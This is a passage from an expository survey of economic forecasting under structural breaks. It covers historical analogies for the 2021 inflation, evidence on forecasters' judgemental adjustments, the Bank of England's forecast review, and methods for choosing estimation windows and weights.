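Foroni and her co-authors corrected their pandemic forecasts with a single past episode, which they chose themselves. When US inflation rose in 2021, economists proposed at least four episodes as guides, and some implied opposite corrections to the same forecast. Researchers have studied for decades how well forecasters' adjustments work, but most of their evidence covers judgement in general, and only a little covers analogies.

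### Four precedents for the inflation of 2021

In June 2021 US consumer prices were 5.4 percent higher than a year earlier, or 4.5 percent higher without food and energy, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2021). Forecasters had to decide whether the high inflation would fade.

In April 2021, White House economists wrote in *Pandemic Prices* that a pandemic on this scale had few parallels, and mentioned short bursts of inflation in 1918, after 1945 and in the early 1950s. By July, three economists at the president's Council of Economic Advisers had settled on the years after the Second World War as the parallel. They pointed out in *Historical Parallels to Today's Inflationary Episode* that in both cases households had saved during the emergency and then spent heavily while goods were scarce. The post-war inflation ended after two years, as supply chains recovered and demand cooled.

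They also named a large difference, which was that the government had imposed price controls during World War II but not during the pandemic. By one estimate, the wartime controls had held the price level about 30 percent below where it would otherwise have been. Prices jumped when the controls expired in 1946, and food prices rose 13.8 percent in a single month.

Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, compared 2021 with the 1960s, when the United States paid for both the Vietnam War and new social programmes. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *C. Peter McColough Series on International Economics With Lawrence H. Summers*, he argued that the fiscal expansion of the 1960s had been much smaller than that of 2021, and that a policy change on this scale would lead people to expect more inflation, which would help to cause it. Central Banking's *Summers fears for Fed's ability to remove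 'punchbowl'* reports that he put the new fiscal expansion at about five times the shortfall in output. On this view, inflation would build up over years, as it had before the double-digit rates of the 1970s.

Others rejected the comparison with the 1970s. Mark Weisbrot, an economist and columnist, argued that expectations had taken many years to shift in the 1960s and 1970s, that oil shocks had added to inflation, and that stronger unions had often tied wages to prices. In November the Harvard economist Frankel (2021) saw a resemblance to the late 1960s but not to the stagnation of the 1970s. The research group Employ America pointed to the 1950s instead. Its *Expecting Inflation* (2022) argues that the usual account of the 1970s can explain the inflation of the 1950s only if the economy's "natural" rates of unemployment and interest reversed course within months.

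The next table shows how much these precedents differ in annual US inflation, in percent, calculated from yearly averages of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index. Nobody published these paths as forecasts, and the starting years are debatable. The last row gives the root MSFE of each path when used as a forecast for 2021 to 2024.

| Year | Post-war, from 1946 | Korean War, from 1951 | Late 1960s, from 1966 | 1970s, from 1973 | Outcome, from 2021 |
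|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| First | 8.3 | 7.9 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Second | 14.4 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 11.0 | 8.0 |
| Third | 8.1 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 4.1 |
| Fourth | −1.2 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Root MSFE | 4.7 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 3.3 | |

Suppose a model forecast 2 percent for every year. Adjusting by the post-war precedent would have lowered the 2024 forecast by 3.2 points, while adjusting by the late 1960s would have raised it by 3.5. For 2022, the same precedents would have raised the forecast by 12.4 and 1.1 points respectively. The flat forecast has a root MSFE of 3.5, so two of the four precedents would have improved on it and two would have made it worse.

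The post-war path has the largest error but the right shape, with inflation rising for two years and then falling. Halving every figure in it reduces its root MSFE to 1.8, the lowest in the comparison. A forecaster in July 2021 had a reason to scale it down, because part of the post-war rise made up for years of price controls, but could not have known that one half was about right. The late-1960s path has the smallest error without scaling, but its inflation was still rising in the fourth year.

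Later events also make the comparison hard to judge. Summers was warning about what would follow if policy stayed loose, but the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero to more than 5 percent between March 2022 and July 2023. Weisbrot's point about oil shocks weakened considerably when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and energy prices rose sharply. In a paper on the 1960s, the Federal Reserve economist Jeremy Rudd concluded that the episode offers few usable lessons except that monetary policy is difficult to make.

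Official inflation forecasts made in mid-2021 were too low. In June 2021 the median projection of Federal Reserve policymakers was 3.4 percent for 2021, 2.1 percent for 2022 and 2.2 percent for 2023, on the price index for consumer spending that they target. Actual inflation was close to 6 percent in both 2021 and 2022 and a little under 3 percent in 2023. In August 2021 the Bank of England projected that UK inflation would peak at 4.0 percent at the end of the year and fall gradually to about 2 percent by the end of 2023. It reached 10.8 percent in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the Bank's projection for that quarter.

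### Model forecasts with and without judgement

To measure what judgement adds, a researcher needs forecasts from the same model with and without the forecaster's adjustments. McNees obtained both from four prominent American forecasting teams, covering about three years and 21 economic variables. He expressed each adjustment as a ratio:

J = adjustment / error of the unadjusted forecast

Suppose the model forecasts 2, the forecaster lowers this to 0, and the outcome is −1. The adjustment is −2 and the unadjusted error is −3, so J, their ratio, is two-thirds. The published error is −1, a third of the unadjusted error. An adjustment improves the forecast if J is between 0 and 2, the same condition as for an analogue when noise is small.

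The adjustments improved 62 percent of the 841 one-quarter-ahead forecasts. About 26 percent of the adjustments went in the wrong direction and 11 percent were more than twice the size needed. A further 17 percent were too large but still helped, so a smaller adjustment would have been better in 54 percent of cases. The table gives the percentage of forecasts that judgement improved for some of the variables.

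| Variable | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term interest rates | 90 | 77 | 60 |
| Consumer prices | 76 | 72 | 61 |
| Output price index (GNP deflator) | 59 | 72 | 85 |
| Real output (GNP) | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| Exports | 63 | 47 | 30 |
| Imports | 36 | 28 | 44 |
| All 21 variables | 62 | 57 | 58 |

The figures for longer horizons are less reliable because the forecasts overlap, and three years contain very few separate two-year periods. McNees also measured the size of the errors, and the adjusted forecasts had the lower root MSFE in 54 of 71 combinations of forecaster and variable one quarter ahead, and in 45 of 71 eight quarters ahead.

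Each team had a fixed rule for taking account of its model's recent errors. McNees treated this rule as part of the model, so his unadjusted forecasts already included it. The 62 percent therefore measures what judgement added to the rule, not how much intercept correction as a whole improved the forecasts.

Wallis and Whitley (1991), in *Sources of error in forecasts and expectations*, compared forecasts that four British teams published from 1984 to 1988 with what their models would have produced without the teams' adjustments. The published forecasts were usually better, even though the unadjusted runs used information that became available later. A good part of the gain came from adjustments that brought the model back in line with the data at the start of the forecast period, as a residual-based correction does.

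A few adjustments may account for most of the total effect of adjustments on a forecast. Turner (1990), in *The role of judgement in macroeconomic forecasting*, broke down one forecast by the National Institute of Economic and Social Research and one by the London Business School. A small number of adjustments changed the forecasts greatly and explained part of the difference between the two teams' forecasts. Turner concluded that forecasters could easily publish an account of these adjustments. With only one forecast from each team, the study cannot show whether the adjustments improved accuracy.

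None of these three studies separates adjustments based on a past episode from those based on recent errors, news or a hunch, so they support adjusting a model but provide no direct evidence for using analogues.

### What forecasters know that models do not

McNees's results for single variables suggest that adjustments help most when forecasters have current data that their models lack. Forecasters could look up current interest rates, which their quarterly models could not use, and they improved nine in ten of the interest-rate forecasts. Reliable current figures for imports did not exist, and adjustments usually made those forecasts worse. Corporate profits are one exception, since forecasters improved those forecasts 74 percent of the time even though the data arrive late.

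Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, gives a broader defence of such adjustments in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024). He points out that no central bank relies entirely on models. Forecasters talk to businesses, read the news and learn a model's weaknesses, so they can allow for events that have no counterpart in the data. For instance, a model estimated on pre-2020 data contains nothing about a government order to close shops. McNees made a similar case, listing droughts, earthquakes, strikes and credit controls among the events that standard models handle badly.

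This argument supports adjusting for a known event. It gives less support to borrowing the size of the adjustment from another episode, because the forecaster's special knowledge is about the present.

### Adjustments to company sales forecasts

Companies produce far more forecasts than economic teams do, which makes the effect of judgement easier to measure. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where planners adjust a computer's demand forecast. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy.

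Planners who raised a forecast were much less likely to improve it than those who lowered it, and more often moved it in the wrong direction. The researchers interpreted this as a general bias towards optimism.

Some adjustments seem to have had little to do with information. Planners changed an average of 75 percent of the statistical forecasts, many by tiny amounts, according to a passage by Fildes and Goodwin quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Judgment Can Add Accuracy*. One pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month, taking about 80 hours of managers' time. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people adjust more of the forecasts that come up early in a meeting and approve the later ones with little scrutiny.

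Demand for a single product differs from GDP, and planners often know about a promotion or a lost customer in advance. The result on size is still consistent with the break-even rule for corrections.

### Asking experts for several analogies

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested the use of analogies directly. In their procedure, each expert lists as many similar past cases as possible, rates how similar each is to the present case, and matches each past outcome to a possible outcome of the present case. An administrator then derives the forecast from these answers, so the expert cannot adjust it at the last step to fit a preferred conclusion.

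Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, used eight real conflicts and asked experts to predict the decisions that the parties made.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Experts without the procedure | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Those with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

Unaided experts did little better than chance. The analogy procedure reduced the share of wrong forecasts from 68 to 54 percent, and letting experts collaborate did not reduce it further. The 60 percent accuracy of experts who recalled several cases and had lived through one of them is harder to interpret. They probably knew more to begin with, so part of their advantage may come from that knowledge rather than the number of analogies.

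The experts also had to choose among a few possible decisions, whereas an economic forecaster needs to estimate the size and timing of an effect. Analogies that identify the right direction may still get both wrong, as the precedents of 2021 did.

### Repeated errors at the Bank of England

Bank of England staff draft a forecast every quarter and discuss it with the nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), who adjust it using their own judgement. The framework for the forecast is a model called COMPASS, in which people always expect inflation to return to 2 percent in the long run. Bernanke reported that the model tended to return the economy to its normal state too quickly, which is the weakness of equilibrium-correction models after a shift.

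Bernanke reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting system at the Bank's request after the inflation of 2021–23. From the second quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2023, the root mean squared error of the Bank's one-year-ahead inflation forecasts was 4.60 percentage points, against 4.67 for the average of outside forecasters. The errors of five other central banks ranged from 3.07 to 5.01 points, and three of the five were more accurate than the Bank.

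Bernanke found a more serious problem in how the Bank built its forecasts. Staff started from the previous forecast and changed it in steps, usually adding each new judgement to the old ones. He wrote that some judgements "paper over problems with the models". Staff did not re-estimate many of the models often enough, partly because the next forecast was always due. Bernanke concluded that these habits may delay recognition of structural change.

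Both can happen in the running example. If a forecaster subtracts 3 from the model's forecast every quarter after the mean has fallen by 3, the published errors average zero, and someone who checks only those errors will not see that the model is out of date. If the forecaster instead closes only a quarter of the remaining gap at each revision, the average errors are −3, −2.25, −1.69 and −1.27, all with the same sign.

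Bernanke did not estimate how much these habits had reduced accuracy. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) partly answers the question by comparing the published forecasts for 2015–25 with forecasts from COMPASS alone. The table gives the root MSFE of COMPASS divided by that of the published forecast, so a figure above 1 means the published forecast was more accurate.

| Series | Current quarter | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
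|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| GDP growth | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The Bank's other models and its judgements greatly improved forecasts for the current quarter, for which staff had fresh data that COMPASS did not use. For inflation two and three years ahead, COMPASS alone did slightly better. However, the comparison favours COMPASS because staff used its 2025 version, in which they had improved the treatment of energy prices after the price shock. They also re-estimated the model every quarter.

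Many of the Bank's errors were persistent. Wages grew less than forecast before the pandemic and more than forecast after it. From 2015 to 2019 unemployment averaged 1.0 point below the forecasts made three years earlier, though a 2015 review had reported that unemployment forecasts tended to be too high. For 2022–25, the two-year-ahead wage forecasts had a bias of 3.1 points and a root MSFE of 3.4, so squared bias made up more than 80 percent of the MSFE. For inflation the share was about 60 percent.

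An autoregression that the staff re-estimated every quarter had the same bias of 3.9 points in its two-year-ahead inflation forecasts for 2022–25, so judgement was not the only cause. Much of the error came from events after the forecasts. The August 2021 forecast missed the peak by 8.2 points, of which the Bank's staff attribute about 4 to energy prices and up to 3 more to the prices of other traded goods.

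The MPC did adjust for one mechanism that the models understated. When prices rise quickly, workers ask for higher pay, which raises prices again. The Bank's staff thought past episodes would be a poor guide to the size of this effect, because the shock was so large and the labour market so tight. They estimated it with several methods, including a model by Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard in which the effect added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023. The MPC raised its forecasts accordingly. The Bank reports that these judgements reduced errors on average, but gives no figure.

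### What the Bank changed in 2025 and 2026

Bernanke recommended that staff identify large errors and their sources, and discuss regularly with the MPC whether to change the model instead of adjusting its output again. The Bank accepted this, and several changes followed:

- Since February 2025 its forecasts have used a version of COMPASS with a better treatment of energy. Staff also built a new model of global export prices and assumed a faster effect of interest rates in the tools they use to study policy.
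- The published forecast used to represent the MPC's "best collective judgement". It is now a projection, based on a staff proposal, that a majority of the members consider a reasonable baseline.
- In January 2026 the Bank published its first evaluation report of this kind, along with the data and the code. Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from forecast errors*, describe the methods.
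- The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for February has a section on risks and sensitivities and a box on what the evaluation found.

The MPC now makes more use of scenarios, which let it consider what would follow from several precedents or assumptions without putting any one of them into the central forecast. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, the Bank published scenarios for the energy shock, which are discussed in Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026). According to Traders Union's *Bank of England oil shock forecasts face credibility questions*, the Bank's August 2025 estimates imply a much larger fall in GDP than these scenarios do, and the April report does not explain the difference.

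It is too early to judge how the changes have affected accuracy. The evaluation report covers forecasts only up to August 2025, and the outcomes of most two- and three-year forecasts made since then are not yet known.

### How the choice goes wrong, and the remedies

A forecaster may pick the episode that comes to mind most easily. In 2021 the 1970s were an obvious comparison because they were the last time Americans had lived through high inflation. The Korean War episode, in which inflation was below 2 percent within two years, was less familiar. McNees linked the excessive adjustments in his data to a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people give too much weight to the details of a case and too little to the general pattern. He did not test that explanation, and his data do not show which adjustments came from memorable episodes. Green and Armstrong's requirement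 to list every similar case directly addresses this reliance on memorable episodes, but they tested the procedure as a whole, not this step alone.

Reliance on a single case is easier to detect. A forecaster who used only the post-war years in 2021 could not have seen that inflation peaked anywhere from 8 to 14 percent in comparable episodes. Averaging the four precedents gives inflation forecasts of 6.3, 7.6, 5.6 and 2.7 percent for 2021 to 2024, with a root MSFE of 1.1. That is far better than any single precedent, partly by luck, because the errors of the post-war and late-1960s paths largely offset each other.

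Forecasters may also prefer a particular answer. The Council of Economic Advisers worked for the president whose spending Summers was criticising, and each side chose a precedent that suited its view of that spending. This does not show that either side chose dishonestly, and both gave reasons that readers could check. The upward bias is better documented in companies. Fildes and his co-authors built statistical models to remove it, which requires the company to keep both the computer's forecast and the planner's version.

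For each forecaster and variable, McNees calculated the fixed factor that, multiplied by the adjustments, would have given the lowest MSFE. For forecasts one quarter ahead, 32 of the factors that passed a lenient statistical test were below 1, meaning that smaller adjustments would have been more accurate, and 13 were above 1. He estimated the factors from the same forecasts he evaluated, so applying them to new forecasts would probably improve accuracy less. To estimate such a factor, a forecaster has to record the unadjusted forecast, the adjustment and the reason for it before the outcome is known.

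## Re-estimating the model instead

Bernanke thought the Bank of England re-estimated its models too rarely. With re-estimation, the forecaster doesn't have to judge how far the mean has moved, but still has to decide how much weight to give data from before the break.

### How much weight old observations get

In a model with only an intercept, every re-estimation method produces a weighted average of past observations. The lecture text *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) treats the methods in this way, as schemes that differ only in their weights. Recursive estimation weights all observations equally, while rolling and post-break windows weight the observations inside the window equally and ignore the rest. Two other methods use older data as well but give them less weight:

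- Exponential smoothing gives each observation a fixed fraction of the weight of the next one, so the weights fade with age.
- Averaging over windows means making a forecast from each of many window lengths and taking the mean of those forecasts.

Let P be the total weight on observations from before the break, δ the shift and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derive the accuracy of any such average:

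MSFE = σ² + P²δ² + σ² × (sum of the squared weights)

Here σ² is the noise in the outcome, P²δ² is the squared bias, and the last term is the noise in the forecast that comes from the data. A long window makes the last term small, but soon after a break it also makes P large.

In the running example, four periods after the break, there are 100 observations around 2 and four around −1. The recursive mean is (100 × 2 − 4 × 1)/104, or 1.88 on average, so its bias is still 96 percent of what it was at the break. The last column of the table gives the MSFE if there had been no break.

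| Method | Weight on old data | Average forecast | MSFE | MSFE without a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, all 104 observations | 96% | 1.88 | 9.33 | 1.01 |
| Rolling, last 20 | 80% | 1.40 | 6.81 | 1.05 |
| Post-break, last 4 | 0% | −1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Weights fading by 5% a period | 81% | 1.44 | 6.98 | 1.03 |
| Weights fading by 20% a period | 41% | 0.23 | 2.62 | 1.11 |
| Average over all windows from 4 to 104 | 87% | 1.60 | 7.76 | 1.02 |

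The last four observations give by far the best forecast here, but they would give the worst without a break. The ranking also changes with time. Twenty periods after the break, the rolling window contains only new data and its MSFE is 1.05, while the recursive mean still has 83 percent of its initial bias. After 100 periods it still has half.

Pesaran and his co-authors show that if the mean drifts a little every period instead of jumping once, the best weights are close to the fading weights of exponential smoothing. By their formula, weights that fade by 20 percent a period suit a mean that typically moves by about 0.22σ each period. After a single jump, smoothly fading weights give too much weight to the observations just before it.

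### Why correcting an intercept and re-estimating it are the same thing

Suppose the model has only an intercept, which the forecaster has estimated as a. The errors over the last m periods are y − a, so their average is ȳ − a, where ȳ is the average of the last m outcomes. Adding that average to the forecast gives

a + (ȳ − a) = ȳ

which is the intercept that least squares would produce from the last m observations alone. The old estimate cancels out, whatever it was. This is why a correction based on four post-break errors had an MSFE of 1.25 earlier, exactly the figure for the post-break window above.

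The errors have to come from the same estimate of a. If the forecaster re-estimates recursively each period and then adds the average of the last four published errors, the result is slightly different. In the running example without noise, those errors average −2.96 because the estimated intercept was already falling, and the corrected forecast is −1.07 instead of −1.

With a slope, the two approaches can give different forecasts. Let b be the old slope, bₘ the slope estimated from the last m observations, x the latest value of the explanatory variable and x̄ the average of the x values that went with the last m outcomes. The average error is ȳ − a − b·x̄, and adding it to a + b·x gives

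corrected forecast = ȳ + b·(x − x̄)

A least-squares line always passes through the averages of the data, so

re-estimated forecast = ȳ + bₘ·(x − x̄)

The forecasts are equal if x is at its recent average or if the slope estimates are equal. Otherwise the forecasts differ by (bₘ − b)(x − x̄). Correcting by the average error is therefore the same as re-estimating the intercept with the slope held fixed.

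Holding the slope fixed is often sensible because a slope estimated from few observations is imprecise. If the intercept in y = 1 + 0.5x falls by 3 and x is now 3, the right forecast is −0.5, and the correction produces it on average. If the squared deviations of the four post-break values of x from their average sum to 3, the slope estimated from those four observations has a standard error of 0.58σ. With σ = 1, the estimate will have the wrong sign about one time in five.

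If the slope has changed, the correction does not remove the error this causes. If we treat the old slope as precisely estimated, re-estimation is more accurate when the slope has moved by more than the standard error of the new estimate. With 40 post-break observations and the same spread of x, that standard error is only about 0.16σ, so the case for holding the slope fixed weakens as data accumulate.

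### Why some old data can help

Even when a forecaster knows the break date, re-estimating the model only on data after the break is often not the most accurate choice, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. Including older observations biases the estimates but also makes them less noisy.

Consider adding a single old observation to n new ones. The squared bias rises from 0 to δ²/(n + 1)², and the noise in the average falls from σ²/n to σ²/(n + 1). The MSFE is lower if

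δ² < σ²(n + 1)/n

With four new observations, including the old one lowers the MSFE if the shift is smaller than 1.12σ. In the running example, where the shift is 3σ, including the old observation would raise the MSFE from 1.25 to 1.56.

Pesaran and his co-authors derive the best share of old observations in the estimation window as σ²/(2nδ²), where σ is the standard deviation, δ is the size of the shift and n is the number of new observations. If there are too few old observations to reach that share, the window should include all of them. For a shift of half a standard deviation and four new observations, the share is one half, so the window has eight observations, four old and four new. The share falls as the shift grows and as new data come in.

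Equal weights within a window are still not the best possible. Pesaran and colleagues show that after a single break the best weights take one value before the break and a higher one after it. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, had already proposed weights that vary between regimes. Boot and Pick give a simpler way to see the result: the best forecast is a mix of the recursive forecast and the post-break forecast, in which the recursive forecast gets a weight of

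1/(1 + ζ), where ζ = (δ²/σ²) / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of old and new observations. ζ equals 1 at the break-even shift given earlier, where the two forecasts are equally accurate. The best mix then gives each of them half the weight. The next table shows the MSFE of each choice for 100 old observations and four new ones.

| Shift, in standard deviations | All data | Last 4 | Best window | Best mix |
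|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.07 (all 104) | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.19 (last 8) | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.93 | 1.25 | 1.24 (last 5) | 1.20 |
| 3 | 9.33 | 1.25 | 1.25 (last 4) | 1.24 |

The gain from adding old data to the last four observations shrinks as the shift grows, and it nearly vanishes for large shifts. The gain also depends on the variance. If the series became noisier at the break, the older observations are more precise and deserve more weight, as Pesaran and Timmermann prove for their regression model. If it became less noisy, the forecaster should use fewer of them.

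With several breaks, the observations from the newest regime may not get the highest weights. Pesaran and his co-authors give an example with 100 observations, in which the mean was half a standard deviation below today's level for the first 30 periods and 1.5 standard deviations above it for the next 30. The best weights give 41 percent of the total to the first 30 observations, 14 percent to the middle 30 and 45 percent to the last 40, so each of the oldest observations counts for more than each of the newest. With these weights, the biases from the two old regimes almost cancel.

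### When nobody knows the date or the size

All of these results assume that the forecaster knows when the break happened, and choosing the best window or mix also requires knowing its size. With four observations after the break, the estimated shift has a standard error of about 0.5σ, too large to measure the small shifts for which old data help most. In simulations by Pesaran and Timmermann, a method that estimated the best trade-off between bias and variance usually did slightly worse than using only the data after the estimated break.

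The break date is even harder to estimate. The usual method is to try every possible date, fit the model separately on each side and keep the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Larger shifts give more precise dates, as Casini and Perron explain, but one method of constructing confidence sets can produce a set that covers the whole sample. When a change is gradual, no single date is correct. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (2026) therefore reports a range of dates, using a rule that penalizes each extra period in the range.

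Misdating the break makes the post-break forecast less accurate. Suppose the sample has 100 observations and the break comes 15 percent of the way through. If the forecaster knows the date, the post-break forecast beats the recursive one when the break exceeds 0.28σ. If the forecaster has to estimate the date, Boot and Pick's calculations imply a threshold of about 0.84σ. For a break 85 percent of the way through, the threshold with an estimated date is about 0.33σ. An early break has to be larger because the estimated date tends to be too late, which leads the forecaster to discard useful data.

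This helps to explain why James Stock and Mark Watson found in 1996 that modelling breaks hardly improved forecasts, even though many US economic series contain them. Pick's summary, *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017), starts from that result. Boot and Pick found with their test that most of the breaks a standard test finds are too small to matter for forecasting. Where at least one of the two tests found a break, relying on theirs instead of the standard one lowered the average MSFE by 5 percent in a model with one lag and 7 percent in a model with six. For a short time after the 2008 crisis, however, their test found about as many breaks as the standard one.

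One alternative is to let past accuracy choose the window. In the cross-validation method of Pesaran and Timmermann, the forecaster

1. sets aside the latest part of the sample, a quarter of it in their simulations;
2. picks a possible starting date for the window, fits the model from that date, and forecasts each set-aside period from the data before it;
3. repeats this for every possible starting date and calculates the MSFE of each;
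4. uses the starting date with the lowest MSFE.

This method does not require a break date, but it reacts slowly. With their settings, the window cannot be shorter than about 35 percent of the sample. In the running example, four periods after the break, the shortest permitted window still contains 33 pre-break observations, and its MSFE is about 8.2.

Pesaran and Timmermann compared such methods in samples of 100 and 200 observations, with 5,000 simulations for each case. When there was no break, the recursive forecast was the most accurate, though the others were at most 2 or 3 percent worse. It was better to estimate the break date first after a large change in the coefficients, but to ignore the date and average over many windows after a small one. When only the variance changed, the recursive forecast was generally best again. In one case the true break was at observation 25 but the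 estimated date averaged 16, so the chosen windows were too long.

Pesaran and his co-authors also derived weights for a forecaster who does not know when the break occurred. They averaged the best weights over all possible dates, so the weights rise smoothly towards the present. Errors in the date of the break affected the weights more than errors in its size. In the running example, the averaged weights give an MSFE of about 7.4, much worse than using the right date but better than the 9.3 from recursive estimation. In an application to GDP in nine industrial economies from 1994 to 2009, they improved on equal weights by more than any other method tried, and methods that relied on estimated break dates did poorly.

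Recent work has mostly looked for windows that adjust themselves. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) tests whether the estimate from a long window fits the latest data much worse than the estimate from a short one, and rejects the long window if the extra loss exceeds a threshold. In its worked example, a series of 500 observations breaks in the middle. The mean of all 500 lies halfway between the old and new levels, so the extra loss is about a quarter of the squared shift. Four periods after the break in the running example, comparing all 104 observations with the last four would give an extra loss of about 8.3. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the extra loss would be 0.23, but noise alone would produce 0.24 on average, so no threshold can reliably distinguish a shift that small from noise.

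*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) extends window selection to regressions that use a few common factors extracted from many series. In its simulations, choosing the window barely reduced accuracy when the coefficients were stable. With a break or a gradual change, the ratio of window selection's root MSFE to that of full-sample estimation fell by at least 0.28. The trade-off also holds for more flexible models. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) proves a bound on the forecast error of a class of models that includes neural networks. One part of the bound shrinks as the window lengthens, and the other grows with the squared size of the break and the squared share of old data.

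*High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) concludes that there seems to be no fully satisfactory procedure for choosing among these methods. It also warns about short windows, which contained no turbulent period before the financial crisis, so models estimated on them did not allow for one. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared methods on 60 economic series and found that none was consistently the best.

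### Weighting the past by similarity

Using a window gives priority to recent data, whereas similarity weighting gives the highest weight to periods that resembled the present, however long ago they were. *A similarity-based approach to prediction* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2011) presents the original form, in which the forecast is an average of past outcomes, each weighted by how closely the conditions at that time match today's. *A Similarity-Based Approach for Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Marcellino, Kapetanios and Dendramis, 2020) uses the idea to handle coefficients that change over time. The block matching of Guerrón-Quintana and Zhong is a similar method.

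The forecaster first chooses features that describe the state of the economy, such as an index of financial stress, and measures the distance between each past period and today on those features. Periods at smaller distances get higher weights. The forecaster then estimates the coefficients by weighted least squares, which minimises the weighted sum of squared residuals. If the only feature is the date, the method is the same as weighting observations by age.

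Suppose 30 normal quarters averaged 2 with a stress index of 0, and 10 crisis quarters averaged −1 with an index of 2. The index is 2 today. If the weight is e raised to minus the squared distance, each crisis quarter gets a weight of 1 and each normal quarter 0.018. The forecast is

(10 × (−1) + 30 × 0.018 × 2) / (10 + 30 × 0.018) = −0.84

whereas the simple average of all 40 quarters is 1.25. With a flatter function that gives normal quarters a weight of 0.37, the forecast is 0.57. How quickly the weights fall with distance is therefore as important as the choice of features.

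If the weights on the normal quarters fall to zero, similarity weighting gives a forecast of −1, the crisis average. An analogue correction gives the same forecast here, because a model fitted to the normal quarters forecasts 2 and its errors in the crisis averaged −3. The two methods differ if normal times have changed since the crisis. If the model now forecasts 2.5 for a normal quarter, the analogue correction gives −0.5 because it carries over the size of the fall, while similarity weighting still gives −1 because it carries over the level the series fell to.

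In a model with slopes, similarity weighting also replaces the slopes with those that held in the similar periods. This can help, since households may respond differently to income in a crisis, but it means estimating every coefficient from a few unusual observations. The 2020 nowcasts, for example, relied on 15 quarters. The method also needs similar periods in the record. With positive weights and only an intercept, the forecast cannot lie outside the range of past outcomes. When the break occurs in the running example, the record contains no period with a mean near −1 that could be given more weight.

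### What re-estimation does to an equilibrium-correction model

Re-estimation poses a particular risk for models with a long-run relationship. In the earlier example, half of any gap between y and its equilibrium closes each period, and the equilibrium falls from 2 to −1. Suppose the forecaster regresses the change in y on an intercept and the previous y without allowing for this shift, using a long sample with half its observations before the shift and half after.

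In one half of the sample y averages 2 and in the other −1, but its average change is about zero in both. Large differences in the level of y therefore go with no difference in its growth, and least squares fits a much weaker pull towards equilibrium. In a long sample, the estimate of the true coefficient of −0.5 is approximately

−0.5 × V / (V + q(1 − q)D²)

where V is the variance of y around its equilibrium, q is the share of observations after the shift and D is the size of the shift. With σ = 1, V is 1.33 and the estimate is −0.19. For a shift twice as large it is −0.06. As it approaches zero, the equation turns into a model in differences, in which the level of y has no effect on its growth.

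The re-estimated equation also has an equilibrium of about 0.5, halfway between the old and new values. The table compares its forecasts with those of the old equation, with and without an intercept correction of −1.5.

| Forecast change in y | When y is −1 | When y is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True average change | 0 | −1 |
| Old equation | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Old equation, corrected by −1.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Re-estimated equation | +0.28 | −0.09 |

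Re-estimation removes most of the error when y is at its new equilibrium, but the re-estimated equation has lost most of its ability to forecast what happens after y moves away. A forecaster who looked only at quiet periods would miss this. The corrected equation is right in both cases because the break did not change the adjustment coefficient, and the correction does not alter it.

Estimating only on post-break data avoids the distortion, but with 20 observations the standard error of the adjustment coefficient is roughly 0.19, as large as the distorted estimate. *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems* (Nocciola, 2019) shows that including pre-break data in the estimation window can improve forecasts from models of this kind under some conditions.

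Castle and colleagues suggest keeping the estimated adjustment coefficient but taking the first difference of the equation before forecasting, which removes the outdated equilibrium. In this example, the forecast change in y is then half its latest change. One period ahead, this gives the same forecast as adding the model's latest error to its original forecast, so the MSFE is also 2σ².

A forecaster who knows the break date can also add a variable that equals 0 before the break and 1 after it, then re-estimate the model on all the data. The coefficient on this variable measures the shift and is estimated from the post-break data. Data from both periods help estimate the adjustment coefficient, which stays close to −0.5. For UK money demand, a term for the new interest rate on deposits could account for the shift instead.

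## Which approach has forecast better

Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008), in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks*, compared corrections with re-estimation more directly than most researchers have. They used simulations of two kinds of break and data on UK money demand after 1984. Other researchers have compared forecasting methods on about 200 economic series and on data from the pandemic, but they usually left out intercept correction.

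### A break that builds up over several periods

The first simulated series has a constant mean for 99 periods and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean then starts rising towards a level that is higher by 1. It rises by 0.18 in the first period of the break, and the remaining distance shrinks by 18 percent in each later period. Castle and colleagues compared four forecasts:

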